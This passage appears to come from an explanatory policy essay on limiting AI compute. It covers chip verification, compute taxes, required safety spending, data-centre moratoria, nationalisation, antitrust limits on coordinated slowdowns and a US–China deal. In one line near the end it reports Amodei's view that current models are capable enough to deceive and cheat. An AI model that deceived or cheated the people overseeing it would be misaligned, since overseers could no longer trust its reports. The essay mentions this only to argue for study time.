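Inspectors would have to watch the chips they know about, track new ones from the factory and find any that an owner has hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that finding hidden chips would be the first of these tasks to become unmanageable.

At known sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared computing job to see whether the results match. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory they use.

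Older chips are harder to locate. Using public sources, Epoch AI found the sites of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Governments could locate more with intelligence services and compulsory declarations. But the draft treaty's limit is 16 H100s, and satellites reliably detect only data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s.

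This gap matters more when the cap is lower. At the rate used earlier, a hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under six days but would need 19 months for 10²⁶. A cap of 10²⁶ would allow more powerful models, but secretly exceeding it would take long enough for someone to notice.

Governments could test some of the checks now, while enforcing export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes one in which a trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away:

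300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500

The method is new, but it intrudes on owners less than an inspector's visit does. It shows roughly where a chip is, but inspectors would need other methods to learn what the chip is computing.

In a 2024 report, Sastry, Heim and colleagues suggested building some limits into the hardware. According to the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, these included a cap on how many other chips each chip can connect to, and a start switch that several parties would have to operate together before a risky training run. The researchers also warned that chip tracking could create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips".

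### Taxes on compute

Economists often recommend taxing an activity that harms bystanders, such as pollution, by the amount of harm it does. A company then continues only if the activity is worth more than its full cost. Applied to the risk of extinction, the calculation would be:

tax = added probability of extinction × 8 billion lives × value of a life

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on compute and this raises the probability that AI kills all 8 billion people by one in ten million. If each life is valued at $10 million, the tax should be $8 billion, or 8% of the spending. If the added risk is one in 100,000, the tax should be $800 billion, or 800%. If Anthropic is right that a careful developer makes everyone safer, the government should subsidize that developer instead. Nobody can measure the added risk well enough to choose among these options.

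The taxes that executives and politicians have suggested have other aims. In 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model, which the government would redistribute as AI displaced workers. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. The exemption's cost is approaching a projected $3.3 billion, according to figures from the research group Good Jobs First cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). People can support ending it simply because they think data centres should pay the same tax as other buyers, even if they don't expect AI to cause a catastrophe. But at 6.25%, the state's sales tax is unlikely to change how many chips the largest companies buy.

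A tax on compute is also unfair to careful developers, because it charges them as much as careless ones for the same chips. Under strict liability, by contrast, a company pays more if it causes more harm. A legislature could reduce the unfairness by refunding part of the tax to developers that pass outside safety tests, but the policy would then depend mostly on those tests.

### A required share for safety

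A government could instead require developers to spend part of the money on safety research, without limiting the total. In 2023 a group of prominent researchers, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked large technology companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The argument for such a requirement assumes only that danger grows when work on performance gets ahead of work on safety.

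Voluntary promises have not worked well. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to Leike's team over four years. It dissolved the team within a year, and former employees said the compute never arrived. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and reducing risks, but he gives no percentage that an outsider could check.

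The main difficulty with a legal minimum is deciding what counts as safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways but also makes it a better product, so a company could meet its quota by relabelling work it would have done anyway. Regulators could count only certain activities, such as monitoring agents and testing containment, or make companies pay for research at independent institutions. Even then, a company might spend the required amount badly. A rule requiring it to pass a particular test is harder to satisfy with wasteful spending, if a good test exists.

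### One company under three rules

Suppose a company spends $100 billion a year on compute. It spends $55 billion on serving customers, $43 billion on making its models more capable and $2 billion on safety research. The $43 billion includes $5 billion for its largest training run, enough to buy 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the $2 rental rate.

| Rule | What it changes | How the company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
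| No training run above 10²⁷ FLOP | The largest run shrinks by 72%, to about $1.4 billion. Total spending can stay at $100 billion | Move the other $3.6 billion to reinforcement learning or reasoning, if the cap does not count them |
| A 20% tax on compute | On a fixed budget, the company buys $83.3 billion of compute and pays $16.7 billion in tax | Rent chips through a foreign affiliate, or buy them before the tax begins |
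| At least 20% for safety research | On a fixed budget, safety research rises to $20 billion and everything else falls by $18 billion | Relabel ordinary product work as safety research |

The cap has by far the largest effect on the training run. Under the scaling law used earlier, a run 72% smaller would have a loss about 6.6% higher. If the company responded to the tax by shrinking everything by 17%, the loss would rise by less than 1%. The tax would have to be about 260% to shrink the run as much as the cap does. Under the original tax, the company could instead raise its budget to $120 billion and buy as many chips as before. Falling prices would also weaken the tax. If computing became 30% cheaper each year, the price including the tax would return to its old level in about six months.

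The safety share would increase a company's total spending on compute if the company refused to cut its other work. To keep spending $98 billion on customers and capability, it would have to spend $24.5 billion on safety. Its compute bill would rise by more than a fifth, to $122.5 billion, though the public might well be safer. In Jensen and colleagues' model of a race between two developers, a legal minimum would make both move compute to safety, which neither would do alone.

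The company could also face a cap on its total compute, say $80 billion at current prices. It would then choose what to cut, and might start with safety research because customers do not pay for it. A legislature that wanted a cap would therefore have good reason to also require that a share of the compute go to safety research.

### Blocking new data centres

A moratorium temporarily stops companies from building new data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national one in December 2025, partly to give democracy time to catch up with AI. A moratorium can serve that purpose only if building fewer data centres slows AI development, but local bans can have much simpler reasons.

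On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ruddock counts 13 states. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that 77% of voters rejected data centre development. Citizens had started more than half of the measures. In Ohio, a group that opposes very large data centres backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed.

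An organiser in Florida told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres when he knocked on their doors. Opponents also worried about water and air pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds land use, local control and the speed of construction. None of these concerns depends on AI being able to kill anyone, so the votes are poor evidence that the public sees compute spending as a threat to life. An AP-NORC poll, cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), is more relevant. It found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, but people have many reasons to think so, including the fear of losing their jobs.

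A company that loses a vote in one town can usually build in another, so a local ban protects the town's residents but does little to slow AI. State moratoria would be harder to get around. Ruddock notes that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause in construction. Even a national moratorium would leave existing data centres running, and their owners could charge higher rents because nobody could build more. A moratorium would also delay data centres meant for hospital records or video streaming. A law aimed at dangerous AI would work better if it limited particular uses of data centres.

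### Public ownership

Schneier and Sanders would separate the research at OpenAI and Anthropic from the data centres if investors abandoned the companies. The researchers would work in something like the national laboratories that the US government funds. The data centres would operate like public water or electricity companies, with regulated prices. A single public programme could save money and energy because it would not need several rival training runs for similar models. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

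The case for this plan holds even if the spending is only wasteful or badly directed rather than dangerous. The plan also depends on the companies failing, which keeps the price low but leaves out the most worrying case, a developer whose models are becoming very powerful. Such a developer would probably be attracting investors, and the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners fair value for it. The US government's whole research budget is about $200 billion, less than a third of what the four largest technology companies expect to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026. Public laboratories would have to work on a smaller scale or get far more money from Congress.

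In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalisation mainly on the grounds that AI is dangerous, calling it a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Ackerman is appalled that a researcher like Hubinger would keep building something he thinks might cause extinction, which comes close to claiming that developers are doing wrong. Ackerman also attacks a bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that might kill more than 50 people, and reads it as permission to kill up to 50. That reading is unfair, because the threshold sets when regulators can use this special power and does not make smaller harms legal.

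Public ownership would remove shareholders' pressure to release models early, but not the rivalry between countries. The US government controlled the production of its nuclear weapons and still built about 31,000 by the late 1960s. A government that owned the laboratories would also be inspecting itself, and whoever held office would control a very powerful technology. Supporters can reply that voters can remove a government but not the board of a private company. That argument holds only if Congress and independent inspectors can see what the laboratories are doing.

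### Why companies cannot simply agree to spend less

If the danger comes from competition, the obvious remedy is for the competitors to slow down together. American antitrust law makes this risky, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly welcomed the proposals the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic,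 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for rules. The Associated Press reports that they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs treat the statement as an early sign of collusion, but the pressure it describes is also a reason companies might need to act together.

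An agreement may be difficult to prove. Four executives can praise the same essay without promising one another anything, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to show an agreement. A formal pact would be much easier to challenge in court. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors but usually condemn limits on output without considering the reasons for them. Chipmakers could also sue over an agreement to buy fewer chips, since the law protects sellers from buyers who combine against them.

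Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competition over price would lead to dangerous buildings. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is so great, but a company that lost would owe three times the damages. A pact would also need inspections and penalties to prevent cheating, which would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had agreed to it.

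Each company can still slow down alone. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests how much longer a company might be willing to wait if its rivals had to wait too. Neither delay requires Anthropic to buy fewer chips, since the chips can serve customers in the meantime.

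Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal duty to stop are not conspiring. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, while Altman says OpenAI does not need to wait for one. President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation. The antitrust problem strengthens the case for public limits but does not show where to set them.

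### If the spending moves to other countries

A limit that applies only in the United States could send the work elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if American developers paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This is a serious objection to any policy that reduces American compute, and it is stronger against a long ban than against a two-month delay.

One reply is to use trade pressure. The United States and its allies control much of the equipment and designs for advanced chips, and could refuse to supply countries that did not accept the limits. Amodei supports both export controls and an agreement with China. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that the two conflict in the long run:

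1. China has fewer advanced chips, so its best chance of catching up is to find better training methods, with AI's help.
2. A ban on AI improving itself would take away that chance.
3. If export controls continued after the ban, China would remain behind permanently.
4. China would therefore do better to refuse the deal.
5. So the United States should offer China equal access to chips in return for accepting the same limits.

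LawAI would keep the controls until a deal is reached, because they give the United States something to trade. It compares the result of such a deal to Cold War treaties that left the Americans and Soviets with roughly equal nuclear forces. The argument is persuasive if both governments fear losing control of AI more than they fear being equal, but a government that mainly wants to win will see equality as a defeat. A deal could also increase the world's spending on chips while making a disaster less likely, which would count against the view that the spending itself is the danger.

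The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but a hotline does not let them inspect each other's data centres. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls a coordinated slowdown an extremely complex process of arms control and expresses doubt that the race can slow. Because a treaty would be difficult, there is good reason to start with checks that are useful without one, such as locating exported chips.

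### Chips that wait for the limit to end

A cap on training does not stop a company from buying chips. Suppose a cap lasts three years and a developer doubles its computing power each year. When the cap ends, the developer can make its next training run eight times as large, a jump it would otherwise have made in three smaller steps. Safety researchers would have had no chance to study the models in between. If gw is right about OpenAI's two years of delayed progress in pretraining, something similar has already happened without a legal limit.

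Governments could reduce the jump by raising the cap gradually, for example by allowing training runs to double every six months. They could also limit chip production, as two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would do. The delay may be worthwhile even if progress is faster afterwards. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now learn from models that are capable enough to deceive and cheat.

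The stockpile of chips is more dangerous if a country leaves a treaty without warning, because the country could then quickly resume large training runs, as Scher and colleagues admit. Destroying the chips and the factories might give other countries a decade to respond, but it would also end most of today's AI services. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips under inspection, which is a reasonable compromise only if other governments are ready to act as soon as the inspectors are expelled.

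### Who gains from a limit, and who loses

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei proposed a slowdown while his company was winning the race. A leading company might well favor a rule that preserves the current ranking. Whether a limit does this depends on its design. If one company has ten units of compute and its rival has five, a rule that both may grow by 20% a year preserves the leader's advantage, while a cap of ten lets the rival catch up. A tax is hardest on start-ups without much cash, unless the first few million dollars of compute are exempt. People who suspect Amodei's motives therefore have reason to examine the details of his plan and to want someone else to write them.

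Limits could also delay medical advances. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because of these benefits. If AI could prevent a tenth of all deaths, as in the earlier example, delaying all its benefits by six weeks would lead to about 690,000 more deaths. The delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than about one in 12,000.

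That estimate assumes that a limit delays everything. A cap on the largest training runs would still let hospitals and laboratories use existing models, and it might make chips cheaper for them by reducing demand from frontier developers. A moratorium on data centres or a tax on all compute would instead raise costs for hospitals and laboratories. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up some benefits while it lasted, possibly for decades. If AI is as useful to medicine as Amodei hopes, a delay that long could lead to hundreds of millions of deaths, so supporters of such a ban need much stronger evidence of danger than supporters of a two-month wait.
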